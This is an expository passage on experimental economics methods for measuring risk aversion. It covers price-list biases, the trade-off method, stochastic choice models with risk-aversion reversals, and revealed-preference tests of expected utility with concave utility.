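Probability weighting could explain a pattern that random mistakes cannot easily explain. Subjects kept the original lottery 66 percent of the time when the alternative spread the $16 prize, but only 49 percent of the time when it spread the $21 prize. Spreading the $21 prize adds to the chance of winning $38.50. In three of the six cases, it raises that chance from zero to 14, 2 or 6 percent, which will attract people who overweight small probabilities. In the other three cases, spreading the $16 prize introduces a 4 or 16 percent chance of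 winning only $1, which the same people will want to avoid. Both effects make the most common pair of answers more likely, even if subjects' utility is concave or linear.

The price list has the same weakness. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?*, consider a person with linear utility who weights probabilities as subjects in earlier experiments typically did. This person gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of about 0.42, and therefore makes five safe choices instead of four. A researcher who assumes expected utility and CRRA would infer a ρ between 0.15 and 0.41, even though the person's utility is linear.

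Drichoutis and Lusk argue that the original list reveals more about probability weights than about utility, because it uses many probabilities but only four sums of money. They designed a second list that keeps every probability at one half and varies the sums. They predicted further choices better when they took the weights from the original list and the utility curve from the new one.

The presentation of a list also affects people's choices. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the question was part of a list than when it was asked alone. James and co-authors (2017) found that some changes to prize spacing increase measured risk aversion, while some graphical displays tend to reduce it.

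Garcia Pola and Goeree (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, registered a larger study that would address several of these objections. They planned to recruit 350 to 400 subjects, offer an "I don't care" option, repeat some questions and avoid probabilities below 10 or above 90 percent. They also planned to identify careless subjects by including choices in which one lottery is obviously better. The registry lists no results, and the 2023 paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or drawn a published reply. Their algebraic argument that the price list can't establish concavity doesn't depend on the experiment, but the evidence that most people's utility isn't concave is much weaker.

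### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a way to measure utility that needs neither a formula nor known probabilities. In one experiment, the subject imagines two investments whose returns, in thousands of German marks, depend on which of two candidates wins an election.

The existing investment pays 80 if candidate 1 wins and 100 if candidate 2 wins. The new investment pays only 10 if candidate 1 wins, and the interviewer asks how much it would have to pay if candidate 2 wins to be equally good. Suppose the subject answers 215, the average among 13 finance researchers. The interviewer then raises the existing investment's payoff under candidate 2 from 100 to 215, leaves everything else the same and asks again. Suppose the subject now answers 345, again the average.

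If q is the probability that the subject gives to candidate 1's victory, the two answers imply that

(1 − q) × [u(215) − u(100)] = q × [u(80) − u(10)]

(1 − q) × [u(345) − u(215)] = q × [u(80) − u(10)].

The right sides are identical, so going from 100 to 215 adds as much utility as going from 215 to 345. The same gain in utility took 115 the first time and 130 the second, so the curve is flatter at higher sums. Two more questions gave averages of 503 and 709, so the steps grew to 158 and 206. If we set u(100) = 0 and u(709) = 1, the utilities of 215, 345 and 503 are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. This gives us five points on the curve without assuming its shape.

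The researcher doesn't need to know q, which can be a mistaken belief or a distorted weight as long as it stays the same across the questions. Under rank-dependent utility, the weight of an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome. In these questions candidate 1's victory always brings the worse one, so its weight stays the same. The method also works under maxmin expected utility, because the worst case is always the distribution that makes candidate 1's victory most likely.

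A researcher can use such sequences to test CRRA and CARA instead of assuming them. Under CRRA, sums that are equally spaced in utility stay equally spaced if we multiply them all by the same number. Under CARA, they stay equally spaced if we add the same amount to each.

### What trade-off studies found

Wakker and Deneffe found mild concavity for money. Across the 36 researchers and students whose answers they kept, the first quarter of the total gain in utility took up 23.8 percent of the distance between the lowest and highest sums, the first half took up 47.5 percent, and the first three quarters took up 73 percent. If utility were linear, these figures would be 25, 50 and 75 percent.

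They then asked the same people a more conventional question, which was what chance of winning the highest sum, with the lowest sum otherwise, would make them give up a sure intermediate sum. For the sum with a utility of 1/4, an expected utility maximizer should accept a 25 percent chance, but the average answer was 35.8 percent. A researcher who assumes expected utility would infer from this answer a much more sharply curved utility function.

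The gap was larger when the outcomes were years of life after an operation. The trade-off answers of the 41 subjects in this analysis implied about the same curvature as for money. When Wakker and Deneffe asked 20 of them the conventional question, the average was 53.5 percent instead of 25. They conclude that people are more cautious about years of life than about money mainly because their choices depart further from expected utility, and that the curvature is similar for both. All of these choices were hypothetical, so they may not match what people would do with real money or real operations.

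Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, extended the method to also measure probability weights. Once we know the utility of several sums, we can infer the weights from choices that involve known probabilities. In Wakker and Deneffe's averages, for example, a 35.8 percent chance of a prize with utility 1 is as good as a sure sum with utility 0.25, so that probability has a weight of about 0.25.

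Abdellaoui found concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses. The result for gains supports the usual assumption of concavity in experiments where subjects can only win money, but the result for losses is a reason not to apply it more widely. People also differ in ways that averages don't show. In the life-years experiment, the second step was longer than the first for 17 subjects, as concavity requires, and shorter for nine.

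### How errors accumulate

The main weakness of the trade-off method is that each answer becomes part of the next question. If a subject's true answer to the first question is 215 but they say 225, the next question starts from 225 and every later value moves up as well. If each answer adds an independent error of the same typical size, the typical error in the nth value grows with the square root of n. Wakker and Deneffe note that the ninth value would then have a typical error three times as large as the first value's.

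Concavity makes an early mistake grow as it is carried forward, because the curve is flatter at higher sums and the same difference in utility corresponds to a larger difference in money. With logarithmic utility and sums that double at each step, an error of 10 becomes 20 at the next value and 40 at the one after that. An early mistake does less harm to comparisons between later steps, because the subject still adds the same amount of utility each time, only from a different starting point.

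The interviewer can check the answers by repeating the sequence with a different pair of sums under candidate 1, but this takes more questions, and subjects already find the method hard at first. Wakker and Deneffe excluded 13 of the 54 people in the life-years experiment. Nine gave inconsistent, incomplete or no answers, and for the other four no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Some subjects may also have added the same amount each time to save effort, which produces the same answers as linear utility.

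When payments are real, a subject who understands the procedure can overstate an early answer to get larger sums in later questions.

A researcher who assumes CRRA needs only a few answers, and because all of them are used to estimate the same coefficient, independent mistakes partly cancel out. As a compromise, Wakker and Deneffe suggest asking trade-off questions but fitting a power function to the answers. This keeps the protection against probability weighting, but the estimate again depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

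## Adding random error to CRRA and CARA models

People often give different answers when they face the same two lotteries again. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008 working paper, published 2011) cites experiments going back to 1951 in which subjects did this, sometimes within minutes. No single utility curve can explain both answers, so researchers who fit CRRA or CARA usually assume that people compare expected utilities with some random error. This lets them use inconsistent answers, but the fitted model can then predict that the more risk-averse of two people will choose the riskier lottery more often.

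### From utility to choice probabilities

Let S be the safer of two lotteries and R the riskier one, with expected utilities U(S) and U(R). In the usual model,

probability of choosing S = F(U(S) − U(R)),

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. Someone who is indifferent chooses each lottery half the time, and a larger difference in utility makes the better lottery a more likely choice. We get this model if people perceive each expected utility with a random error and pick whichever lottery seems better. The two standard versions are

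logit: 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[U(S) − U(R)]))

probit: Φ([U(S) − U(R)]/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The logit parameter λ measures precision. At λ = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at very high values people almost always choose the lottery they prefer. The probit parameter σ is the standard deviation of the error, so a higher σ means more noise.

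The table applies the logit model to Holt and Laury's original price list. The person has square-root utility, u(x) = 2√x, and without errors would make six safe choices.

| Row | Chance of a safe choice, λ = 5 | Chance of a safe choice, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 83% |
| 6 | 62% | 53% |
| 7 | 27% | 45% |
| 9 | 2% | 31% |

Researchers usually estimate the coefficient ρ and the precision λ together by maximum likelihood. For any pair of values, they multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to the choices the subject made. A computer then searches for the pair with the highest product. Roughly, ρ determines where in the list the chance of a safe choice falls below one half, and λ determines how steeply it falls.

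A single slip can lower the estimated precision a lot. If this person picks the risky lottery in row 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 17 percent at λ = 1 but only 0.03 percent at λ = 5. Many researchers therefore add a tremble probability, a small chance, the same for all lotteries, that the subject picks at random.

### More risk averse, but likelier to take the risk

Multiplying u by ten does not change anyone's preferences, but if λ stays the same, it makes their choices less random. In the CRRA formula, raising ρ changes both the scale and the curvature of u, so two people with the same λ but different values of ρ can differ greatly in how reliably they choose the lottery they prefer.

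Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a working paper published in 2018, give a simple example. One option is a sure $5, and the other is a gamble that pays $60 with 10 percent probability and $1 otherwise. A CRRA person prefers the gamble if ρ is below about 0.19 and the sure $5 if it is higher. With λ = 1, the logit model gives these probabilities:

| CRRA coefficient | Chance of choosing the gamble |
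|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Above ρ = 0.75, more risk-averse people take the gamble more often. When ρ is large, sums well above $1 have utilities close to zero, and the utility of $1 also approaches zero because the formula divides by 1 − ρ. The utility difference between the two options therefore shrinks towards zero, and the probability of taking the gamble approaches one half.

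Estimation is difficult because two coefficients of risk aversion can imply the same probability of taking the gamble. Someone who takes it a third of the time could have a coefficient of either 0.32 or 2. If λ is fixed at 1, someone who never takes it gets an estimate of 0.75, however risk averse they are, because the sure $5 is most likely to be chosen at that coefficient. Raising the stakes makes the problem worse. As all the payoffs grow in proportion, this turning point falls from 0.75 towards 0.19, the coefficient at which the person is indifferent between the two options.

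Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, under CRRA and CARA, a pair of lotteries has such a turning point whenever less risk-averse people prefer one lottery and more risk-averse people prefer the other. The turning point can be low even for ordinary experimental questions. In four price lists used in a Danish experiment, the turning points for the rows with equal probabilities lie between 0.29 and 0.61.

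Wilcox traces the problem to a gap between Pratt's theorem and the error model. The theorem implies that if one person is indifferent between a sure sum and a gamble, a more risk-averse person prefers the sure sum. The error model also requires the utility difference between the two options to keep growing with risk aversion, which the theorem doesn't imply.

### Anne and Bob

Sung and Wincelberg show in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that estimating separate noise for each person can't remove the problem. In their example, a researcher uses a probit model and estimates that Anne has a CRRA coefficient of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, while Bob has a coefficient of 0.3 and a variance of 1. Anne is therefore more risk averse and less prone to error. Each chooses between a sure $8 and an even chance of $4 or $12, and then between the same options with all payoffs tripled.

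| Choice | Person | U(S) − U(R) | Divided by σ | Chance of the sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4/$12 | Anne | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.60 |
| $8, or $4/$12 | Bob | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.57 |
| $24, or $12/$36 | Anne | 0.212 | 0.300 | 0.62 |
| $24, or $12/$36 | Bob | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.65 |

Anne is more likely than Bob to take the sure sum at the original payoffs, but less likely once the payoffs are tripled. The gap then keeps growing as the payoffs rise. At ten times the original payoffs, Anne takes the sure sum 65 percent of the time and Bob 81 percent.

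This happens because multiplying all payoffs by k multiplies a CRRA person's utility difference by k^(1−ρ). Tripling the payoffs multiplies Anne's difference by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or about 2.16. The ratio of Bob's difference to Anne's grows in proportion to k^(0.8−0.3), the square root of k, while the ratio of their noise stays the same. Bob therefore eventually overtakes Anne, in this case once the payoffs are about 1.96 times their original size. Under CARA, adding a large enough sum to every payoff has the same effect.

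So far, Anne's and Bob's errors have had the same type of distribution. Sung and Wincelberg extend the result to any smooth F, which may be of a different type for each person. Near zero, a smooth F is almost a straight line, so a small utility difference t raises the chance of choosing S above one half by about F′(0) × t. We can make the difference as small as we like by replacing R with a lottery that gives R with a small probability q and S otherwise. This multiplies both people's utility differences by q and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the stakes are already high enough for that ratio to outweigh any difference in F′(0), Bob is more likely than Anne to choose S when q is small enough.

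A reversal found this way may be tiny, because both probabilities are close to one half, so the general result proves only that reversals exist. Examples like the one above show that they can be large enough to matter.

The reversals also remain if the noise varies continuously between pairs of lotteries, or if the error applies to certainty equivalents instead of expected utilities. One model that avoids reversals gives each person a fixed chance, such as 90 percent, of choosing the lottery they prefer, with at least as high a chance for the more risk-averse person. But it implies that people make mistakes as often when one lottery is far better as when the two are nearly equal.

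### When reversals are unavoidable

Suppose A is more risk averse than B. Sung and Wincelberg prove that, with continuously varying noise, reversals are unavoidable if and only if the ratio

u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

has no upper limit. Second derivatives matter because a small risk with variance v around a sum x lowers expected utility by about −u″(x)v/2. The error model uses this loss directly, without dividing by the slope u′ as the Arrow-Pratt measure does.

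For two CRRA people with coefficients a and b, the ratio is (b/a)x^(a−b), which grows without limit as x rises. For Anne and Bob it is 0.375√x. Bob's noise is √2 times Anne's, and the ratio reaches √2 when x is about $14.20. If one lottery is a mean-preserving spread of another, Anne is more likely than Bob to choose the safer one when all payoffs are below $14.20, and Bob is more likely to choose it when they are all above $14.20.

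Within a limited range of payoffs, reversals disappear if the more risk-averse person has little enough noise. Wilcox found roughly this pattern in an experiment by John Hey in which 53 subjects each made 500 choices over payoffs of £0, £50, £100 and £150. The subjects estimated to be more risk averse were also estimated to have less noise, by just enough to prevent reversals in the mean-preserving spreads that Hey used. But the same estimates would produce reversals at slightly higher stakes, if the subjects chose between lotteries over £100, £150 and £200.

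### Contextual utility and random parameters

Wilcox's own solution is contextual utility, which measures each utility difference relative to the range of payoffs in the pair:

probability of choosing S = F(λ[U(S) − U(R)] / [u(z_max) − u(z_min)]),

where z_max and z_min are the highest and lowest payoffs in either lottery. The idea comes from research on perception, in which people confuse two tones more often when they hear them as part of a wider range of tones. In the choice between $8 and the gamble on $4 or $12, the scaled difference is 0.105 for Anne and 0.039 for Bob. Tripling the payoffs changes neither number, so if Anne is at least as precise as Bob, she is always more likely to play safe. In one well-known data set, Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, found that contextual utility explained and predicted choices as well as or better than other error models.

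Wilcox's guarantee covers pairs of lotteries with three possible payoffs between them. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, give a counterexample with six. One lottery pays 4 or 7 with equal probability, and the other pays 2, 3, 8 or 10. Under CRRA, the scaled difference in favour of the safer lottery peaks at about 0.267 when the coefficient is around 5.5, and then falls towards 0.25. The failure is small and occurs only at very high levels of risk aversion.

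Apesteguia and Ballester recommend random-parameter models, which put the error in the coefficient. Each time the person faces a choice, they draw a coefficient at random from around their usual value ρ and choose the lottery that is best for that coefficient. If ρ* is the coefficient that makes someone indifferent and the errors have a logistic distribution,

probability of choosing R = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(ρ − ρ*))).

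The probability of choosing the gamble always falls as ρ rises. In the example with the sure $5, where ρ* is 0.19, setting λ to 2.5 gives a 20 percent chance of choosing the gamble when ρ is 0.75 and a 1 percent chance when ρ is 2.

The weakness of this model is that it allows no mistakes when all the coefficients a person might draw favour the same option. Every risk-averse person prefers a sure $8 to an even chance of $4 or $12, so if the draws are always positive, Anne and Bob must both take the $8 every time. Researchers have to add trembles to explain any other choice. Sung and Wincelberg also show that random-parameter models can produce a subtler reversal when people choose from three or more lotteries.

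### A weaker standard

Keffert and Schweizer think the critics ask for too much. Suppose lottery X pays 4, 9 or 12 with equal probability, while lottery Y pays 4 with probability 1/3 and 10 with probability 2/3. Someone with CRRA utility prefers Y if their coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 4.91. But an extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst payoff, which is 4 in both lotteries, and is therefore nearly indifferent. There is no reason to expect this person to choose Y more reliably than a moderately risk-averse one.

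They measure the strength of a preference by the amount we would have to add to every payoff of the worse lottery to make it as good as the better one. In this example, the amount is largest at a coefficient of 6 and then declines. Their criterion requires the safer choice to become more likely as risk aversion rises, but only in pairs where this amount also rises. These pairs include all choices between a sure payoff and a gamble. Under CRRA and CARA, they also include pairs of two-payoff lotteries with the same probabilities, as in Holt and Laury's list.

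Anne and Bob choose between a sure sum and a gamble, so their reversal is a defect even by this weaker standard. The same is true of the example with the sure $5. Keffert and Schweizer's argument works for some error models, but not for the one that adds errors to CRRA or CARA expected utility.

They propose adding the random error to the compensating sum. Anne would need about $0.77 added to both payoffs of the gamble to like it as much as the sure $8, and Bob would need about $0.31. Tripling the payoffs triples both sums, so with equal noise Anne is still more likely than Bob to choose the safe option.

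Under CARA, this model is the same as applying the error to certainty equivalents. Sung and Wincelberg find reversals in that model too, but with equal noise these occur only in pairs like X and Y, where the strength of preference itself declines.

Under CRRA, certainty equivalents don't meet even the weaker standard. Of the 40 pairs in the Danish experiment, 36 violate it. This affected the estimate for one participant, whose answers implied a coefficient above 1.16 in three of the four lists and between 0.15 and 0.65 in the other. The certainty-equivalent model gave an estimate of 3.23, while the compensating-sum and random-parameter models gave estimates of about 1.

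### Utility curves that can avoid reversals

Researchers can also keep the ordinary error model and change the utility function, but extra flexibility alone isn't enough. Expo-power functions, which Holt and Laury used, have the same defect as CARA and CRRA, and so do most HARA functions. Sung and Wincelberg recommend two kinds of utility function family whose second derivatives stay within a fixed ratio.

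One alternative is equicautious HARA utility, in which −u′(x)/u″(x) = a + bx and everyone has the same b but their own a. With b = 1, the utility function is ln(a + x). If Anne has a = 0 and Bob has a = 10, the utility differences between $8 and the gamble are 0.144 for Anne and 0.025 for Bob. At 100 times the payoffs, they are 0.144 and 0.140, and Bob's never exceeds Anne's at any scale. With equal noise, Anne is therefore always more likely than Bob to choose the safer option. The drawback is that this model assumes everyone has nearly the same relative risk aversion at high stakes.

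The other kind adds two exponential or two power functions:

u(x) = w × f(x) + (1 − w) × g(x).

The researcher fixes a high coefficient for f and a low one for g and estimates only the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. With exponential functions, a person with a lower weight makes the same choices that someone with a higher weight would make with more background wealth.

These sums can avoid reversals, but don't always do so. If Anne's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, excluding reversals at all stakes can require Anne's noise to be at most two thirds of Bob's. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit can be one ninth. Sung and Wincelberg argue for both kinds of family on theoretical grounds and don't fit either to choice data.

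### Ranking people by an estimated coefficient

A higher CRRA coefficient lowers the certainty equivalent of every gamble under the person's fitted curve, but the fitted model doesn't necessarily predict safer choices. If a researcher observed Anne and Bob only at the tripled payoffs, Bob would take the sure sum more often and still receive the lower coefficient.

The problem distorts estimates more under some assumptions about noise than under others. Keffert and Schweizer fitted five error models to the choices of the 253 participants in the Danish experiment, who each answered 24 or 40 questions. When they added errors to expected utility and assumed the same noise for everyone, all the estimated coefficients fell between −1 and 1. Letting noise vary between participants changed 164 of these estimates by more than 0.2, mainly by raising the coefficients of the most risk averse. In each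 of the other four models, at least 199 estimates changed by less than 0.2.

With individual noise, the expected utility model gave coefficients similar to those of the other models, at least between −1.84 and 2.21, the range the questions could measure. A ranking of people within one experiment can therefore be fairly robust if each person answers enough questions and the researcher doesn't assume the same noise for everyone.

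The size of the coefficient is less certain. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated a single coefficient for all the Danish participants and got 0.66 with the standard model, which adds errors to expected utility, and 0.75 with random parameters. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Apesteguia and Ballester attribute these gaps to bias in the standard model. But Keffert and Schweizer's compensating-sum model gives 0.87 for the whole group. The random-parameter and compensating-sum models both meet the weaker standard, yet their estimates differ by 0.12, more than the 0.09 between 0.66 and 0.75.

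A researcher who claims that one person is more risk averse than another can reduce this ambiguity by also reporting how often the fitted model predicts that each will choose the safer option at the relevant stakes.

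## Testing expected utility with concavity alone

A fitted CRRA or CARA model produces a coefficient for everyone, including people whose choices no utility curve could explain. Economists can use revealed preference theory to test whether any curve fits, because it derives the consequences of a set of choices without assuming a formula for utility. Its best-known test is for utility maximization in general, and later work has added the requirements of expected utility with a concave u.

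### Consistency with some utility function

If a person buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, economists call A revealed preferred to B, and strictly revealed preferred if B would have cost less than A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles in which A is revealed preferred to B, B to C and so on down to Z, but Z is strictly revealed preferred to A.

The following choices violate expected utility. A subject has 12 to spend in each of two rounds. At prices (1, 2) she buys (2, 5), meaning 2 units of asset 1 and 5 of asset 2. At prices (2, 1) she buys (5, 2). Each bundle cost 12 when she bought it, and the other would have cost only 9, so her choices imply that she strictly prefers each bundle to the other.

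Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP holds exactly when some increasing utility function over bundles explains all the choices. It also holds exactly when we can find numbers Vₖ and λₖ > 0 for each round k such that, for every pair of rounds j and k,

Vⱼ ≤ Vₖ + λₖ pᵏ·(xʲ − xᵏ).

Here Vₖ is the utility of the bundle bought in round k, λₖ is the utility of an extra unit of money in that round, and pᵏ·(xʲ − xᵏ) is how much more bundle j would have cost than bundle k at round k's prices. These inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) showed how to test choices in this way, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand without assuming a formula for utility.

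Afriat's theorem implies that if any utility function over bundles explains the choices, a concave one does too. Echenique calls this the theorem's best-known implication. Because budget lines are straight, a person never picks a bundle where their indifference curve bows away from the origin, so the data contain no evidence of such regions. This result applies to utility over whole bundles, but assuming that the Bernoulli function u is concave does restrict choices.

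Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly someone violates GARP, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the largest fraction we can multiply every budget by and still have the choices satisfy GARP. In the example above, cutting both budgets to 75 percent leaves 9 in each round. The other round's bundle then costs exactly the subject's budget, so neither preference is strict, the violation disappears, and her CCEI is 0.75. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) calculated violation indices for 38 consumers and found their behaviour very close to utility maximization.

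A CCEI of 1 means that someone maximizes some utility function, which is much weaker than maximizing expected utility. Suppose the two states are equally likely and we observe only the purchase of (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). A single choice can't violate GARP, so the CCEI is 1. But (5, 2) offers the same payoffs with the same probabilities for 9 instead of 12. Anyone who cares only about payoffs and their probabilities, and prefers more money to less, would do better to buy (5, 2) and spend the remaining 3 on more of either asset.

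### Turning concavity into inequalities

A person who maximizes expected utility gets the same extra utility, λₖ, from the last unit of money spent on each asset they hold in round k. One more unit of asset s costs pₛ and adds μₛu′(xₛ) to expected utility, so

u′(xₛ) = λₖpₛ/μₛ.

If the probabilities are known, λₖ is the only unknown on the right-hand side. The ratio pₛ/μₛ, which economists call the risk-neutral price, is the price of the asset relative to its probability.

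Concavity means that the slope of u never rises. So whenever one amount is larger than another, in any two states and any two rounds, the slope at the larger amount can't be greater:

if xₛ in round k is larger than xₜ in round j, then λₖpₛᵏ/μₛ ≤ λⱼpₜʲ/μₜ.

The researcher needs to find positive values of λ, one for each round, that satisfy all these inequalities. An experiment with 50 rounds and two states has 100 amounts. If they are all different, the researcher can sort them by size and compare only neighbours, which leaves 99 linear inequalities in 50 unknowns.

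If a solution exists, the researcher can use it to draw a curve u with slope λₖpₛ/μₛ at each observed amount and straight segments connecting these points. Since u is concave, the slope condition guarantees that every observed choice was a best choice. The inequalities are therefore necessary and sufficient for expected utility with a concave u.

*Nonparametric Tests of Models of Investor Behavior* (Varian, 1983) derived inequalities of this kind for investors, and *Expected utility maximization and demand behavior* (Green and Srivastava, 1986) derived them for people who consume several goods in each state. Both sets of inequalities contain unknown utility levels as well as the unknown λs. *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2014) showed that with only one good per state, such as money, a researcher can eliminate all the unknowns and check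 a condition on observed prices and amounts alone.

### Two choices that no concave curve explains

Let the two states be equally likely. At prices (1, 2) a subject chooses (8, 2), and at prices (1, 3) she chooses (7, 3). She spends 12 the first time and 16 the second.

These choices satisfy GARP. In the second round, (8, 2) would have cost 14, so she strictly prefers (7, 3). In the first round, (7, 3) would have cost 13, more than she had, so that choice doesn't contradict the preference. Her CCEI is 1. One concave utility function over bundles that explains both choices is the smaller of 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 24 and x₁ + 3x₂ − 14.

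Expected utility requires more. From the slope condition,

u′(2)/u′(8) = 2 and u′(3)/u′(7) = 3.

The curve's slope would have to fall by a factor of three between 3 and 7, but only by a factor of two between 2 and 8. This is impossible for a concave curve, because the range from 3 to 7 lies inside the range from 2 to 8. The choices also violate Kubler and colleagues' condition. The subject holds more of asset 1 in the first round (8 compared with 7) at the same price, and more of asset 2 in the second round (3 compared with 2) at 3/2 times the price. The product of the two price ratios is 3/2, but a concave u requires it to be at most 1.

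The problem also appears if we imagine that the subject had 13 to spend at prices (1, 2). With a strictly concave u, a larger budget can't reduce either holding, so she would buy at least 8 of asset 1 and at least 2 of asset 2. That leaves only the bundles on the line from (8, 2.5) to (9, 2). She would be choosing one of them over (7, 3), which also costs 13. But at prices (1, 3), where she spent 16 on (7, 3), all of them cost 15.5 or less. A GARP violation would appear only if the experimenter had offered her this budget.

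If we fit CRRA to each choice separately, the first implies ρ = ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5 and the second implies ρ = ln 3/ln(7/3), or about 1.30. Least squares on the CRRA demand equation, using both choices, gives about 0.89. With this coefficient, she would buy about (6.3, 2.9) and then (8.5, 2.5), which means less of asset 2 in the second round, when she actually bought more. No concave u can explain both choices, but the researcher cannot tell this from the estimate. An increasing u that is not concave could explain them.

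### Unknown probabilities

If the researcher doesn't know the subject's beliefs, the probabilities μₛ become unknowns too. The slope condition then contains products of unknowns, but taking logarithms turns these into sums, so linear programming still works. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found a condition on prices and amounts that holds exactly when the choices are consistent with subjective expected utility (SEU) and a concave u.

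Their condition concerns lists of pairs of observed amounts, with the larger amount first in each pair, in which each state and each round appears as often among the larger amounts as among the smaller ones. This balance makes the unknown beliefs and λs cancel out. The researcher divides the price of the larger amount by the price of the smaller one in each pair and multiplies the ratios together. The condition holds if the product is at most 1 for every such list.

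In the example, the pairs (8, 7) and (3, 2) form such a list, and their product is again 3/2. So no belief about the states makes the subject's choices consistent with expected utility and a concave utility function. If she thinks state 1 is m times as likely as state 2, the two slope ratios become 2m and 3m, and the second is still larger.

Beliefs do matter for other choices. Suppose a subject buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (10, 4) at prices (2, 1). Both times she buys more of the asset that costs twice as much. SEU can explain the first choice only if she thinks state 2 is at least twice as likely as state 1, and the second only if she thinks state 1 is at least twice as likely as state 2, so no single belief explains both. The choices also satisfy GARP, since (10, 4) would have cost 18 in the first round and she spent only 5.

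### Exact tests of CRRA and CARA

Researchers can test CRRA and CARA just as strictly. If the probabilities are known, a subject's choices must imply the same coefficient in every round. The subject who chose (8, 2) and (7, 3) fails both tests, because these choices imply CRRA coefficients of 0.5 and 1.30 and CARA coefficients of 0.116 and 0.275.

Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testing theories of financial decision making*, derived tests for unknown probabilities. Subtracting the demand equation for one round from the equation for another removes the belief. If a prime marks the second round, this leaves

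CRRA: ρ × [ln(x₁/x₂) − ln(x₁′/x₂′)] = ln(p₁′/p₂′) − ln(p₁/p₂)

CARA: A × [(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁′ − x₂′)] = ln(p₁′/p₂′) − ln(p₁/p₂).

A set of choices passes if one positive coefficient solves the equation for every pair of rounds and every pair of states. In the example, CRRA would need a coefficient of about −0.75 and CARA about −0.20, so both fail. Chambers and colleagues consider only CRRA coefficients between 0 and 1, but the same algebra applies to coefficients above 1.

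If someone's choices pass the CRRA or CARA test, and prices and amounts vary enough, the choices determine a unique risk-aversion coefficient and a unique belief. If we assume only concavity, many utility curves usually fit the same choices, so we can at best put bounds on risk aversion.

The next table shows how much each assumption rules out. It lists the amounts of asset 2 that the subject could buy under each assumption at prices (1, 3) with a budget of 16, given the first choice of (8, 2) and known, equal probabilities.

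| Assumption | Possible amounts of asset 2 | Share of the budget line |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility over bundles | less than 4 | 75% |
| Expected utility with concave u | up to 2.67 | 50% |
| CARA | exactly 1.62 | a single point |
| CRRA | exactly 1.33 | a single point |

Someone who bought (10, 2) in the second round would be consistent with expected utility and a concave u, but not with CRRA or CARA. The exact tests of CRRA and CARA are also much more sensitive to small mistakes. They consist of equations, so a mistake of any size leads to a failed test, while the inequalities that test concavity usually leave some room for error.

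### Minimal e

Almost any error can make choices fail the test, so researchers need to know how far the choices are from expected utility. Echenique and colleagues argue that the CCEI is unsuitable because it changes the size of the budget, while expected utility restricts how choices respond to relative prices. They instead measure how much relative prices would have to change to make the choices consistent with expected utility.

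For known probabilities, they multiply each price pₛ in round k by a factor εₛ. In every round and for every two states s and t, the factors must satisfy

1/(1 + e) ≤ εₛ/εₜ ≤ 1 + e.

Minimal e is the smallest e for which some concave u explains all the choices at the distorted prices. It is zero when the choices fit expected utility exactly.

In the two-choice example, asset 2 costs twice as much as asset 1 in the first round and three times as much in the second. To make the choices consistent, we must raise the first ratio and lower the second until they meet at √6, or about 2.45. Each ratio changes by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22, so the minimal e is about 0.22.

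Distorting beliefs gives the same result. The subject's choices would fit expected utility if she thought state 1 had a probability of about 55 percent in the first round and 45 percent in the second. Echenique and colleagues prove that distorted prices, distorted beliefs and random multiplicative shocks to the utility of each state always give the same minimal e. Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen independently proposed an equivalent measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

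For unknown probabilities the definition is slightly different. A distortion that is the same in every round has no effect, because a different belief could produce it. In their experiment with unknown probabilities, Echenique and colleagues therefore compare the distortions in each pair of rounds k and l:

(εₛᵏ/εₜᵏ)/(εₛˡ/εₜˡ) ≤ 1 + e.

Under this definition, minimal e for the example is 0.5, since the relative price in one round has to change by a factor of 1.5 compared with the other. This is higher than 0.22 only because the two definitions use different scales, so their values aren't comparable.

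### Results from three large panels

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure for known probabilities to three earlier budget-line experiments, each with more than 1,000 subjects. Many subjects had a CCEI close to 1 but made choices that were far from consistent with expected utility.

A researcher who uses a high CCEI to justify fitting a risk-averse expected utility model would therefore often fit the wrong model. The CCEI can identify people who don't maximize any utility function, but it can't distinguish expected utility maximizers from people who maximize other utility functions.

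People whose choices were closer to expected utility also had lower estimated coefficients of risk aversion, while the CCEI was unrelated to these coefficients. The highest coefficients therefore tended to come from the people whom the estimated model described worst, which is a reason to be careful with the upper end of any distribution of CRRA estimates.

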